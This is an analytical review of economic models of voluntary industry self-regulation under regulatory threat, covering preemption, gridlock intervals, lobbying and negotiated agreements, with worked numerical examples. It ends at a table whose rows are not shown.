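Advocates who can campaign very cheaply therefore get voluntary effort only if the law is almost certain to fail or almost certain to pass. The table also shows the effect of strengthening the threat by lowering k with ρ fixed. At ρ = 0.5, the group is blockaded if k is 0.25 or more. As k falls to 0.15 and then 0.10, effort rises to 0.2 and then 0.3 units, but at a k of about 0.073 it drops from 0.354 to zero. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* has the same lower edge, but here it exists at every ρ below 1.

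The assumption that cost is the square of effort narrows the gap. If every unit of effort cost the same, and the mandate and k were still 0.5 and 0.05, the industry would do nothing from about 0.11 to 0.89, instead of from 0.17 to 0.75. Firms whose costs don't climb steeply have less reason to make a voluntary effort to avoid the risk of the full mandate.

### Less voluntary effort can still mean more effort

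A threat strong enough to end voluntary effort can still produce more effort on average. At ρ = 0.5 the industry volunteers nothing, but half the time the law passes and requires 0.5 units. The average is 0.25, which is more than the 0.167 the industry volunteers at ρ = 0.15. Someone who cares only about average pollution could reasonably prefer the stronger threat.

The regulator's own measure, z − z², reverses the ranking. The certain 0.167 units are worth 0.139, while an even chance of the full mandate is worth 0.125, because the early units of effort do the most good relative to their cost and half the time the public gets none of them. Subtracting the group's campaign spending lowers the 0.125 to 0.075. At ρ = 0.9 the industry volunteers 0.444 units, worth 0.247 out of a possible 0.25, and nobody has to campaign.

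Both measures get worse just past the lower boundary. When ρ rises from slightly below 0.17 to slightly above it, average effort falls from 0.21 units to 0.09 and doesn't recover until ρ passes about 0.4. A government that makes a law somewhat more likely and then stops can easily end up in this range.

### Threats that build up over time

Lyon and Maxwell suggest that the result could describe how an issue develops over time. If ρ rises as an issue matures, voluntary action might come early, pause, and then resume. They think this might help explain why environmental groups applaud some voluntary programmes and distrust others. They also propose comparing places at the same point in time, since an issue can be more mature in one state than in another.

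The comparison between places fits the model more naturally than the story about time, because the industry in the model chooses its effort once, starting from zero. In the story about time, the industry's past effort would remain, since the model also assumes that effort is irreversible.

Suppose ρ is one in six and the industry has volunteered 0.2 units. ρ then rises to one in five, and the group wants 0.25. An industry starting from nothing would refuse, since 0.25 units cost 0.0625 and doing nothing costs 0.05. But an industry that has already done 0.2 units would top up, because the extra units cost only 0.0225, while a campaign would add an expected 0.042 to its costs. The same is true of each further small rise in ρ, so an industry that took each step as it came would keep adding to its voluntary effort throughout the range in which the original model predicts it would do nothing.

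If ρ instead leaps from one in six to one in two, perhaps because of an accident or an election, the industry would have to double its effort at an extra cost of 0.12. Letting the campaign go ahead would add 0.105. It does no more, and the group campaigns. On this reading, a quiet period is likeliest in an industry that faces a serious threat suddenly or for the first time. (A far-sighted industry might also see the whole string of top-ups coming and refuse the first one. Working out when it would do so needs a model with many periods, which this isn't.)

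### A harsher law is different from a likelier one

In the paper M is always 0.5, because the regulator picks the mandate that is best for society. But real proposals vary a lot in strictness, and the preemption condition can be extended to cover this by letting M change while everything else stays put. The industry then preempts only while

M < k / [ρ(1 − √ρ)]

With k = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, the group is blockaded up to a mandate of 0.10 because it has too little to win. From 0.10 to about 0.34, the industry preempts, and its voluntary effort rises from zero to 0.24. Beyond 0.34, the industry makes no voluntary effort, however harsh the mandate.

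This happens because the group's discount is 0.10 units whatever the mandate is. Its offer is therefore half of a 0.2 mandate but three quarters of a 0.4 mandate. An industry facing even odds will do at most 71 percent of the mandate (the square root of 0.5) to avoid the gamble, so it accepts the first offer and turns down the second.

So the saying that moderate threats work and strong ones fail holds in this model for strictness, at any given ρ below one, but not for probability, where threats of middling probability fail. The next table combines strictness and probability for k = 0.05.

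| Passage probability ρ | Group blockaded up to a mandate of | Industry preempts up to a mandate of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.06 | 1.08 |

An industry that is 90 percent sure of losing will preempt a mandate three times as strict as one it would preempt at even odds. A legislator whose harsh bill has drawn no response can therefore make the bill either more likely to pass or milder. Cutting the mandate from 0.5 to 0.3 at even odds raises voluntary effort from zero to 0.2 units. If the milder bill is also easier to pass, so that ρ rises to 0.7, voluntary effort reaches 0.23. The group expected a net 0.20 from campaigning for the harsh bill, so it ends up slightly better off by asking for less.

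A possible objection is that mandates usually get stricter because people have come to care more about the harm, which also gives advocates more reason to campaign. To allow for this, let each unit of effort be worth b to the group instead of 1, and let the regulator raise the mandate to match, to b/2. At ρ = 0.5 and k = 0.05, the pattern stays the same but the boundaries move, with the industry doing nothing up to a mandate of about 0.22, preempting up to 0.41 and giving up beyond that.

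### When the industry can't tell how costly a campaign would be

All this assumes the industry knows k. Usually it would have to guess, and the second half of the paper examines what happens when the guess gets less reliable. The organising cost can now be low, medium or high. Lyon and Maxwell keep its average fixed and move probability from the medium value to the two extremes, so the threat gets more uncertain without getting stronger or weaker on average.

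The industry then has four sensible choices. It can do nothing, or it can do just enough to keep out a group with high costs, one with medium costs, or one with low costs. Doing enough to keep out a low-cost group keeps every group out, but it takes the most effort.

Their simulations use a ρ of 0.9, with the low cost 0.05 below the average and the high cost 0.05 above it. The table gives the industry's best choice of effort.

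| Average organising cost | Almost certain to be medium (99%) | Probably medium (66%) | All three about equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

(The simulation moves in steps of 0.01 and so rounds effort up. That is why it gives 0.45 where the formula gave 0.444.)

When a campaign costs 0.17 on average, greater uncertainty about its cost raises the industry's effort. The industry would normally do 0.32 units, enough to deter a medium-cost group from campaigning. Stopping there is too risky when there is a one-in-three chance that the group has low costs and a campaign would have a 90 percent chance of passing the law. The industry therefore does about 0.05 units more, which deters even a low-cost group.

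When campaigns cost 0.05 on average, greater uncertainty lowers effort. A low-cost group can now campaign for free, and only voluntary effort equal to the full mandate would stop it. The industry therefore doesn't try to deter a low-cost group and considers only the other two cases. Since there is now a fair chance that the group has high costs, the industry cuts its effort to 0.39 and accepts the risk of a campaign.

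The second result holds by a narrow margin. With all three costs about equally likely, 0.39 units cost the industry an average of 0.210, compared with 0.213 for staying at 0.45. The first result has a wider margin (0.134 against 0.143) but depends on the law being likely to pass. If ρ were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the same spread of costs around 0.17 would leave the industry's choice unchanged, because a surprise campaign would be less dangerous. Lyon and Maxwell derive a condition consistent with this. Keeping out every possible group is certain to be worthwhile for the industry if the spread of costs, as a fraction of the average, is less than ρ times the probability that costs are low.

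They tentatively suggest that a campaign group should keep firms guessing if firms expect it to stay out, and be predictable if they expect it to act. An organisation with a long list of causes, such as the Sierra Club, can't campaign on most of them, so it might want to sound equally committed to all. A narrower one, such as the National Audubon Society, might do better to make its intentions plain. These are conjectures from a model with three possible costs, and the paper offers no evidence on how either group behaves.

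Uncertainty helps explain why regulation sometimes follows voluntary effort, which the basic model can't. In that model the industry knows k, so it either preempts regulation successfully or doesn't try. If it has to guess k, it may do enough to satisfy a typical group but then face an unusually determined one. Suijs and Wielhouwer mention a case that would fit. In the early 1990s, American companies disclosed more about their environmental liabilities while the Securities and Exchange Commission was threatening to act, but they didn't disclose enough, and further rules came in 1996.

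### What becomes of the advice to make threats strong and credible

Lyon and Maxwell use their results to challenge two pieces of advice. Alberini and Segerson call for a strong and credible threat combined with reliable monitoring. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003) judged that the environmental effectiveness of voluntary programmes was often questionable and their economic efficiency generally low. As Lyon and Maxwell quote it, the report argued that many programmes would do better under "a real threat of other instruments being used" if industry missed suitable targets.

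Lyon and Maxwell contrast this with the behaviour of American companies in 2004. The Bush administration had flatly rejected mandatory limits on greenhouse gases, yet a growing number of firms were cutting emissions. Twenty-eight large companies had formed the Chicago Climate Exchange and committed themselves to a 4 percent reduction by 2006. This is consistent with the model, in which an industry makes a small effort when a law is unlikely but still possible. But it is weak evidence for the model, because the firms could have had other reasons, such as wanting a say in later rules, and Lyon and Maxwell acknowledge that companies sometimes do.

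The paper also uses the word "weak" loosely when it says that weak and uncertain threats bring more effort in its simulations. The threat in those simulations is weak in that a campaign is expensive, but once a campaign starts, the law passes nine times out of ten.

Hedge funds are an opposite case. In 2007 Harvey Pitt, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told them that regulation was coming and that the only question was whether it would come from the government or from themselves. According to Suijs and Wielhouwer, the funds did not become open enough to prevent government regulation, and both the United States and the European Union later regulated them. An industry would behave this way if it faced a likely law in the middle range, or if each of its members waited for the others to act. Suijs and Wielhouwer's model suggests the second explanation.

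How far the model supports the standard advice depends on what "strong and credible" means. If it means that a law is nearly certain unless the industry acts, the model supports the advice, and voluntary effort is at its highest. If it means making a law more likely than it was, the advice may backfire, and the danger is greatest when a government can only turn an unlikely law into a fairly likely one. If it means proposing a harsher law, the model gives a reason to be careful at any probability short of certainty.

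Another advantage of the OECD's version is that its threat is conditional. Later OECD guidance repeats the idea, advising governments to indicate that they could take further action if an industry misses its negotiated targets. Such a threat implies a promise to leave the industry alone if it meets the target. Firms that believe the promise will accept any target up to √ρ × M, which rises steadily with ρ. At even odds this limit is 0.354 units, so firms would accept a target of 0.3 but not 0.4. The gap in Lyon and Maxwell's model arises when nobody can make such a promise on the advocates' behalf.

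Both the advice and the objection to it leave out lobbying, which threatened industries plainly do. In this model the industry opposes the law but cannot change ρ, so its only alternative to preemption is to wait for the vote. Lyon and Maxwell report similar results from an earlier version in which lobbying by both sides determined ρ. Those results might not hold where blocking the law costs very little. Suppose the industry could cut ρ from 0.9 to 0.5 once a campaign had begun. Advocates who expected this would settle for 0.4 units of effort, which would cost the industry 0.16, while fighting would cost it 0.125 plus the lobbying bill. If lobbying cost less than 0.035, the industry would volunteer nothing, even though the law had looked almost certain to pass.

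## The view that firms lobby when a law is cheap to block

A firm can weaken or prevent a law by restraining itself or by lobbying, and if either costs little, the firm has less reason to spend money on the other. Baron (2014), in *Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics*, reaches this conclusion by examining which laws a legislature can pass. Lyon and Maxwell reach a related conclusion using a model of pollution taxes, by examining how much opposition a law provokes.

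### The range that no coalition can change

Baron's treatment of legislatures builds on the theory of the US Congress in *Pivotal Politics* (1998), by the political scientist Keith Krehbiel. Opponents can stall a bill in the Senate by refusing to end debate (a filibuster), and ending it takes three fifths of the votes. Overriding a president's veto takes two thirds. Krehbiel argued that the deciding vote on a bill is the one that completes these larger majorities, not the one that completes a bare majority.

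In a hypothetical legislature, 11 members are numbered 0 to 10. Each member's number is the amount of effort that member wants from an industry, and each prefers whichever of two outcomes is closer to that number. Ending a filibuster takes 7 votes and overriding a veto takes 8. The president wants no regulation and vetoes any bill that would tighten regulation.

Suppose the current rule requires 4 units. A stricter bill needs 8 votes to survive the veto, and the 8 members who most favor regulation are numbers 3 to 10. Member 3 thinks 4 units is already too much, so the bill fails. A bill to relax the rule needs 7 votes to get past a filibuster, and the 7 members most likely to support it are numbers 0 to 6. Member 6 thinks 4 units is too little, so that bill fails too. Both bills would also fail if the current rule were anywhere else between 3 and 6 units. This range is called the gridlock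 interval, and no change to a rule within it can win enough votes, even if a simple majority wants one.

For an industry that no law covers yet, only the lower edge of the interval matters. The industry's current behavior is the policy that legislators would be changing. If it does nothing, member 3 will support any law up to 6 units, since 6 is no further from 3 than 0 is. In Krehbiel's model, as described in Magazinnik's MIT lecture slides, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, the middle member proposes a bill, which then has to survive the filibuster and the veto. Here the middle member is number 5, who proposes 5 units, and the bill passes. The next table shows the results for other levels of voluntary effort, with the cost of effort still equal to its square.

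| Effort the industry already makes | Strictest law member 3 accepts | Law that passes | Cost to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 25 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 12.25 |
| 3 | 3 | none | 9 |

The industry does best by volunteering 3 units, just enough to reach the edge, because volunteering less brings a law that requires more than 3 and going further gains it nothing. Baron's result has this form. He adds that going to the edge takes away the power of whoever controls the agenda. If member 8 could make the legislature a take-it-or-leave-it offer, an industry that had volunteered nothing would end up with 6 units instead of 5, but an industry already at 3 would face neither requirement.

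In this example, unlike the models in the previous two sections, a law is certain to pass on one side of the threshold and certain to fail on the other, so voluntary effort doesn't collapse in some middle range. Partial effort also helps the industry, since 2 units cut its final cost from 25 to 16. In Lyon and Maxwell's preemption model, partial effort only adds to the cost.

It also makes some kinds of threat irrelevant. If the middle member came to want 7 units instead of 5, but member 3's position did not change, the industry would still volunteer 3 units. Public opinion could shift strongly towards regulation in most of the country without affecting a firm that watches only the pivotal member.

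An election can have a much larger effect. Suppose the new president favours strict rules and will sign whatever passes. A bill then needs only the 7 votes that end a filibuster, so member 4 becomes pivotal and the edge moves from 3 to 4. If the industry is still at 3 units when the new legislature meets, the middle member can pass a law requiring 5, because member 4 is as happy with 5 units as with 3. The industry must then add two units, when adding one before the election would have prevented the law. A cautious firm might therefore keep a margin above the edge before a close election, at least if effort takes time to put in place.

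### How lobbying moves the edge

Magazinnik points out that Krehbiel's model has no interest groups. In Baron's model, the firm lobbies to reduce the amount of self-regulation it needs, so lobbying and self-regulation are substitutes.

In the 11-member legislature, lobbyists could try to get member 3 to vote like member 2, which would move the edge from 3 to 2. Moving it on to 1 would require both of them to vote like member 1, and moving it to 0 would require three members to vote like member 0. The three steps therefore take one, two and three moves, if a move means shifting one member by one unit. The savings get smaller at the same time. Going from 3 units of effort to 2 saves the industry 5, the next step saves 3 and the last saves 1. If the industry can only take whole steps, its best choice depends on the price of a move like this:

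| Price of a move | Moves the industry buys | Voluntary effort | Spending on lobbying | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

As lobbying gets more expensive, the industry does less of it and restrains itself more. (Spending is a poor guide to this. The industry spends 3 in both of the middle rows, but gets three moves for its money in one and a single move in the other.)

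Greater public attention can raise the price, because a legislator whose voters are following an issue presumably takes a bigger risk by siding with the industry. Baron's activists therefore draw the attention of the pivotal legislators' constituents to the issue. In the table, publicity that raises the price of a move from 1 to 3 raises voluntary effort from 1 unit to 2, even though nobody has changed the proposed law or spoken to a legislator. Publicity in the district of member 8 would have no effect, because the industry was never going to lobby that member.

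Activists can also target the firm directly, which Baron calls private politics. They threaten a damaging campaign unless the firm meets a demand, for instance by driving away its customers. This can push self-regulation into the interior of the gridlock interval, further than any legislature would have taken it. Suppose activists demand 4 units and can credibly threaten a boycott that would cost the industry 20. Meeting the demand costs at most 16, so the industry meets it. Lobbying to move the edge down from 3 would then save the industry nothing, because 4 units already puts it beyond the reach of legislators.

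So the claim that firms restrain themselves less when laws are cheap to block applies only to restraint motivated by legislators. Firms with consumer brands may still restrain themselves because they fear activists. Baron finds that self-regulation prompted by activists shrinks when campaigns cost more and when a firm would still suffer some harm after conceding to one. He also finds that activists moderate their demands to get more restraint in advance, which can lead the firm to tolerate a campaign.

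### When a skilled legislator breaks the gridlock

A policy at the edge of the gridlock interval may be less safe from new legislation than it looks. In *Incorporating Legislative Effectiveness into Nonmarket Strategy*, Volden and Wiseman (2016) object that models building on Krehbiel's, among which they count Baron's, treat all legislators as equally good at making laws. In their model, one lawmaker can improve a bill in ways that everybody likes, for example by finding a less costly compromise or a better solution to the problem. A pivotal member will accept a stricter law than they would like if the bill is good enough in other respects.

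Their formula is easy to apply to the 11 members. Let the skilled lawmaker be member 8, and let c be the cost to this lawmaker of adding one unit of quality, where a unit is worth 1 to every member. The distance between member 8 and pivotal member 3 is 5, and the lawmaker can now break the gridlock whenever the industry is doing less than

3 + 5/c

A clumsy lawmaker, with a c of 50, moves the edge only to 3.1, while a c of 5 puts it at 4. An industry that has stopped at 3 units will then get a law requiring 4, even though nobody has changed their opinion about regulation.

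When c is 5, the law requires 4 units whether the industry has volunteered 2, 3 or 3.9, and volunteering 4 to avoid the law takes as much effort as obeying it. The industry therefore has no reason to volunteer more than 2. Skilled opponents get more total effort from an industry, but the industry may volunteer less of it.

### A harsh proposal weakens its own chances

In Baron's approach, a legislature either can or cannot act. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell 2000; published version 2003, *Journal of Public Economics*) instead gives the law a probability of passing, which falls as the industry's losses from the law rise. Lyon and Maxwell take this assumption, which stands in for lobbying, from an earlier paper by Lewis.

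The firms in the model sell the same product at a fixed world price but differ in profitability. Each firm's pollution does a fixed amount of harm, x, unless the firm installs a clean technology, which is cheaper for the more efficient firms. The industry first decides how many firms will install the technology voluntarily. A regulator who cares about social welfare then decides whether to pay a fixed cost to propose a pollution tax. If the tax passes, every firm must install the technology, pay the tax or shut down.

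Without opposition, the regulator would set the tax at x, so that firms pay for exactly the harm they do. But all three responses to the tax hurt firms, and a higher tax raises the industry's total losses. The regulator therefore proposes a tax below x, which is less valuable but more likely to pass.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose, as in earlier sections, that a mandate of M units costs the industry M² and is worth 20M − M² to society, so the ideal mandate is 10 units. Suppose also that the law would be certain to pass if it cost the industry nothing, and that its chance of passing falls by 2 percentage points for every 3 units of cost.

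| Mandate | Cost to industry if it passes | Chance of passing | Value to society if it passes | Expected value | Industry's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 89% | 64 | 57 | 14 |
| 6 | 36 | 76% | 84 | 64 | 27 |
| 8 | 64 | 57% | 96 | 55 | 37 |
| 10 | 100 | 33% | 100 | 33 | 33 |

The regulator does best by asking for about 6 units, well short of the ideal. If opposition were more effective, so that each unit of cost cut the chances by a full percentage point, the regulator would ask for 5, and a proposal for 10 would have no chance.

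The last column shows that a harsher proposal is not always a stronger threat, which matters for the saying that a threat must be strong to work. The industry has less to fear from a proposal for 10 units than from one for 8, because the harsher proposal is much less likely to pass. A harsher mandate can therefore end voluntary effort by weakening the threat, whereas in the previous section it could do so by making preemption more expensive.

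According to Lyon and Maxwell, the regulator proposes a tax further below the ideal when the chance of passage is already low and when that chance is very sensitive to the industry's losses. The gap is also larger when a higher tax would mostly collect money from firms without changing what they do, since raising the tax then brings opposition and little else. Surprisingly, a regulator who has more to gain from passing a tax proposes a weaker one, because losing the vote would be worse.

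### How restraint can disarm an industry

In this model, firms that have already installed the clean technology don't have to pay the tax, so they have less reason to oppose it. Voluntary effort therefore leaves the regulator with less to gain from a tax, but also makes the tax easier to pass.

Suppose the industry in the last example has volunteered 3 units before the regulator proposes a mandate of 6. The law would now add 33 to social welfare instead of 84. But it would also cost the industry only another 27 instead of 36, so its chance of passing rises from 76 to 82 percent. The regulator's expected gain falls to about 27, when it would have fallen to 25 if the opposition had stayed as strong as before. The effect is small here, but it gets bigger as the vote becomes more sensitive to losses. Accordingly, Lyon and Maxwell prove that the industry can preempt the tax if that sensitivity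 is low enough and the regulator's cost of making a proposal is high enough. (The condition is sufficient but not necessary.)

Early effort makes firms lobby less in this model but more in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, because lobbying works differently in the two. In that paper, lobbying reduces how much the rule requires. Here it decides whether the rule passes at all, and complying with the rule costs a firm less once it has done part of the work. Real lobbyists do both, so whether early effort leads to more or less lobbying probably depends on how far a bill has progressed.

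Another stage of the model explains a kind of voluntary programme that has little to do with threats. If the tax fails, the regulator can offer a subsidy to firms that install the technology. Lyon and Maxwell call this a public voluntary agreement. In practice the subsidy is usually technical advice and good publicity. It is weaker than a tax, partly because public money is costly to raise and partly because a subsidy never drives out firms whose profits are smaller than the harm they do.

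Firms may act voluntarily to preempt a tax, but they have no reason to head off a subsidy. If lobbying has made the tax so unlikely that the regulator would rather go straight to the subsidy, firms do nothing on their own. They lose nothing by waiting, because early and late adopters get the same subsidy. Lyon and Maxwell find that when firms do preempt the tax, society is better off than if they had done nothing and the regulator had proposed it. Offering the subsidy instead of the tax can therefore do harm if the threat of the tax would have led to a better outcome.

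### The energy tax of 1993

Lyon and Maxwell had in mind the Clinton administration's attempt to tax energy, mainly through a BTU tax, which would have charged for fuels by their heat content, measured in British thermal units. According to a June 1993 newspaper report they quote, lobbyists began planning its defeat in December 1992, a month before Clinton took office and two months before Congress received the plan. The president of the National Association of Manufacturers helped to organise 1,400 lobbies into the American Energy Alliance. His association, the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Petroleum Institute provided most of the money.

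Other groups lobbied for exemptions, and by June the tax was full of loopholes. It had no clear popular support and was heading for defeat in the Senate, so the White House withdrew it.

The climate plan that replaced it in October aimed to bring greenhouse gas emissions back to their 1990 level by 2000, a target the country missed. The plan's subsidies included $200 million a year for energy-efficient technology. Alden Meyer of the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that there was "no prospect of hammers or sticks" if its voluntary measures failed.

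Johnson & Johnson joined at least four of the programmes. A case study that Lyon and Maxwell draw on attributes this mainly to the help the programmes offered, which included lighting seminars, a telephone hotline, free software and a database of electric motors and their vendors. Officials from the Environmental Protection Agency told Lyon and Maxwell that the agency used such programmes when it had no legal authority to do more, and none of them mentioned a regulatory threat as a reason. A rise in the number of voluntary programmes may therefore mean that an industry has already blocked a law, so anyone who counts programmes to measure how firms respond to threats should first check who set them up.

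The case mostly fits the model, in which opposition defeats a tax and the government falls back on subsidies. But in the model, weakening a proposal makes it more likely to pass by reducing the industry's losses, and this tax failed despite its loopholes. Perhaps each exemption encouraged other groups to ask for one, or perhaps the tax had so many exemptions that nobody still wanted to defend it. It's also hard to say how much lobbying contributed to the failure, since a tax without popular support might have failed anyway.

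### Putting a price on blocking

Lyon and Maxwell's taxation model has no separate price for lobbying, and opposition follows automatically from losses. To see how such a price affects the outcome, we can add a blocking cost, B, to their preemption model from the previous section. This example was invented for this report.

As before, the mandate is 0.5 units, a campaign costs the advocacy group 0.05, and the law passes with probability 0.9. Once a campaign begins, the industry can pay B to cut that probability to 0.4. If the industry has volunteered nothing, its expected cost from fighting is 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.10, plus B.

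If B is 0.12, fighting costs 0.22. The industry can instead keep the group at home by volunteering 0.444 units, which costs 0.198, so it restrains itself and doesn't lobby. If B is 0.02, fighting costs 0.12. The price of preemption has also come down, because a group that expects to face lobbyists will settle for 0.375 units. But those cost 0.141, so the industry volunteers nothing and lobbies. (If it had to hire the lobbyists before the group made its decision, preempting with 0.375 units would cost 0.161, and it would still rather fight.)

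Lowering the cost of blocking the law, with nothing else changed, cuts voluntary effort from 89 percent of the mandate to zero. Average effort falls from 0.444 units to 0.2, because effort now occurs only when the law passes, which is 40 percent of the time.

Intermediate prices produce something stranger.

| Blocking cost B | Effort needed to preempt | Cost of preempting | Cost of fighting | What the industry does |
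|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.375 | 0.141 | 0.12 | Lobbies |
| 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.141 | 0.15 | Volunteers 0.375 |
| 0.08 | 0.444 | 0.198 | 0.18 | Lobbies |
| 0.12 | 0.444 | 0.198 | 0.22 | Volunteers 0.444 |

When lobbying costs 0.05, the industry volunteers 0.375 units and never has to lobby, because the group knows the industry would block the law and so doesn't campaign. When lobbying costs 0.08, an industry that has already volunteered 0.375 units wouldn't pay for it, since blocking the law would save only about 0.055. The group would foresee this and campaign. As in the taxation model, volunteering has removed the industry's incentive to lobby. The industry would need to volunteer 0.444 units to prevent a campaign, and it prefers to volunteer nothing and lobby against the law.

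This back-and-forth disappears if the industry has to pay for its lobbying in advance. It then lobbies when B is below about 0.098 and restrains itself when B is above that. I wouldn't rely on the exact pattern, since it depends on when the industry pays, but both versions give the same result when blocking is very cheap or very expensive.

The effectiveness of lobbying matters as well as its price. If lobbying could only cut the probability from 0.9 to 0.8, fighting would cost the industry at least 0.20, so it would restrain itself even if lobbying were free. If lobbying could cut the probability to 0.08 for the same 0.02, the group wouldn't campaign, because it would spend 0.05 for an expected gain of 0.04. The industry would then neither restrain itself nor lobby, and an observer might wrongly conclude that nobody had ever thought of regulating it.

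### Whether firms can count on lobbying

The example assumes that the industry knows what lobbying costs and what it will achieve. Some evidence suggests that lobbying usually costs defenders of the status quo very little. According to a Cato Institute review, *Lobbying and Policy Change*, by Baumgartner and colleagues, found that little changed on most of the issues it followed. Groups that defended existing policy generally had an easy time and often didn't need to mobilise at all. Policymakers have limited attention, and opponents of a change can always argue that its results are uncertain.

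However, if most proposals fail without opposition, then ρ was low to begin with, and an industry that lobbied against a failed bill may have spent money to block something that would have failed anyway. A firm could easily conclude from such experience that blocking is cheap, and find out otherwise when a proposal has real support.

It's also doubtful that money buys votes as the 11-member example assumes. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, model lobbying as a grant of information, political intelligence and labour to selected legislators, and reject the idea that it exchanges money for votes. On that account, an industry that wants to stop a bill needs legislators who are willing to use the help. Giving members 0, 1 and 2 more staff support wouldn't by itself change how member 3 votes, so changing that vote could be very expensive even if lobbyists are cheap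 to hire.

Advocates can also reintroduce a blocked law. Suppose B is 0.02 and the advocates will try once more if they lose. The law then has a 64 percent chance of passing in one of the two attempts, and the industry's expected cost, including the second round of lobbying, rises from 0.12 to about 0.19. Volunteering 0.375 units at a cost of 0.141 is now the better choice. (This ignores the benefit of delay, which may be the industry's main reason for lobbying.) Lobbying should therefore replace voluntary restraint most completely when a law's supporters get only one good chance, as they might after an unusual election or a scandal that people will soon forget.

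Lobbying can also provoke a backlash. Suppose there is some chance that the press exposes the industry's campaign and the outcry makes the law certain to pass. With B at 0.02 and no second attempt, the industry should still lobby unless the chance of exposure is above about one half. The threshold is this high because the law was likely to pass anyway. But if the outcry would also raise the mandate from 0.5 units to 0.7, the industry should stop lobbying once the chance of exposure passes about one in five.

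## The view that self-regulation and lobbying work together

Many firms both regulate themselves and lobby, although Baron's finding that the two are substitutes suggests that a firm will rely on one and neglect the other. BP, for example, signed a letter on climate change from a group of business leaders to the British prime minister, and was later accused of lobbying against a US senator's proposal for compulsory limits on carbon dioxide. De Bettignies and Robinson (2015), in *When Is Social Responsibility Socially Desirable?*, mention this case and cite a 2011 study by Richter, in which about 28 percent of the firms in a widely used corporate responsibility database also lobbied. On average, firms that did both had a higher market value relative to their assets than firms that did only one.

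One explanation is that early self-regulation leaves a law's supporters with less to gain from fighting for it, so the firm's lobbyists face weaker opposition. A less intuitive explanation is that lobbying makes self-regulation profitable, because a firm can get credit for exceeding a legal requirement only if the requirement is low.

### How early effort weakens the regulator's push

The regulator in Fleckinger and Glachant's model can raise a law's chance of passing, ρ, by working harder on the case for it, but each further point of probability costs more than the last. If the firm has already made V units of effort, the law would add W(M) − W(V) to social welfare. The regulator therefore pushes up to the point where

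marginal cost of raising ρ = W(M) − W(V)

Early effort raises W(V), which shrinks the right-hand side, so the regulator settles for a lower ρ.

Suppose, as in Lyon and Maxwell's preemption model, that V units of effort cost the firm V² and add V − V² to welfare, so the ideal mandate is 0.5 units. Raising the law's chance of passing to ρ costs the regulator ρ²/4. If the firm does nothing voluntarily, the regulator raises that chance to 50 percent. If the firm has already done 0.1 units, the regulator raises it to only 32 percent, and at 0.25 units, to 12.5 percent. The firm does best with about 0.18 units, which cuts its expected cost from 0.125 to 0.077.

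The regulator still pushes a little, so this isn't preemption in the strict sense. Partial self-regulation helps the firm here because each additional step reduces the threat a little. It was wasted against an advocacy group that runs either a full campaign or none at all.

### Why the same effort can help or harm the public

The same example shows why Fleckinger and Glachant find that early effort benefits the public when the regulator can only legislate, but harms it when the regulator would otherwise negotiate an agreement. Welfare here is measured after subtracting what the regulator spends on the law, and a "strong" regulator is one with all the bargaining power.

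| Situation | Early effort | What happens | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law only, firm idle | 0 | 50% chance of 0.5 units | 0.063 |
| Law only, firm acts first | 0.18 | 21% chance of 0.5 units, otherwise 0.18 | 0.157 |
| Agreement with strong regulator, firm idle | 0 | 0.35 units | 0.229 |
| Agreement with strong regulator, firm acts first | 0.18 | 0.28 units | 0.200 |
| Agreement with weak regulator | 0 | 0.07 units | 0.063 |

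In the first two rows, the regulator could push as hard as before. This would take the same resources and give the law the same chance of passing, but the public would have 0.18 units instead of nothing if the law failed. The regulator eases off only because that is better still, so the public must gain.

With an agreement, the firm does what the agreement requires, which is more than it volunteered. Its early effort then matters only as a bargaining move, not as a fallback for the public, so the firm will make that effort only if doing so lowers the final figure. Because that figure is already below the ideal of 0.5, lowering it makes the public worse off.

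If the regulator is weak, the firm makes no early effort to self-regulate. It can already get such a regulator to accept a deal worth no more than the law would be. Volunteering would only improve what the public gets without a deal, so the firm would have to concede more to reach one. In this example, the firm volunteers early only when the regulator's share of the bargaining power, on a scale from zero to one, is above 0.375.

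Nobody can stop firms from restraining themselves, but governments could ban negotiated agreements, and the paper examines whether they should. The ban would have to bind in advance, because once negotiations begin, a regulator always prefers a deal to a fight. At the two extremes in the table, a ban would raise welfare from 0.063 to 0.157 if the regulator is weak and lower it from 0.200 to 0.157 if the regulator is strong. In this example, the ban breaks even at a bargaining share of about 0.41. A government that doubts its own negotiators may therefore do better to legislate or do nothing than to negotiate.

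Both results depend on the regulator's influence over ρ. If the law is sure to pass and the regulator can change only its strictness, early effort leaves welfare unchanged, because the firm does just enough to make legislating not worthwhile. The results also depend on timing. In Lyon and Maxwell's taxation model, where early effort is good for society, the agreement comes only after a law has failed, so early effort can't weaken the regulator's bargaining position.

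### Adding the firm's lobbyists

In another variant the firm fights back. The regulator spends R, the firm spends L on lobbying, and the law's chance of passing equals the regulator's share of the total:

ρ = R/(R + L)

Let ΔW be what the law would add to welfare, W(M) − W(V), and let ΔC be what it would add to the firm's costs, C(M) − C(V). Each side spends until its last dollar earns back exactly a dollar:

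Regulator: ΔW × L/(R + L)² = 1

Firm: ΔC × R/(R + L)² = 1

Together these imply that R/L = ΔW/ΔC, so each side spends in proportion to what it has at stake. It follows that

ρ = ΔW/(ΔW + ΔC)

L = ρ(1 − ρ) × ΔC

(The paper's appendix prints the formula for the regulator's spending where the firm's should be. The conclusions survive the correction.)

With the same costs and benefits as before, the numbers are:

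| Early effort V | Passage probability ρ | Firm's lobbying | Regulator's spending | Firm's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
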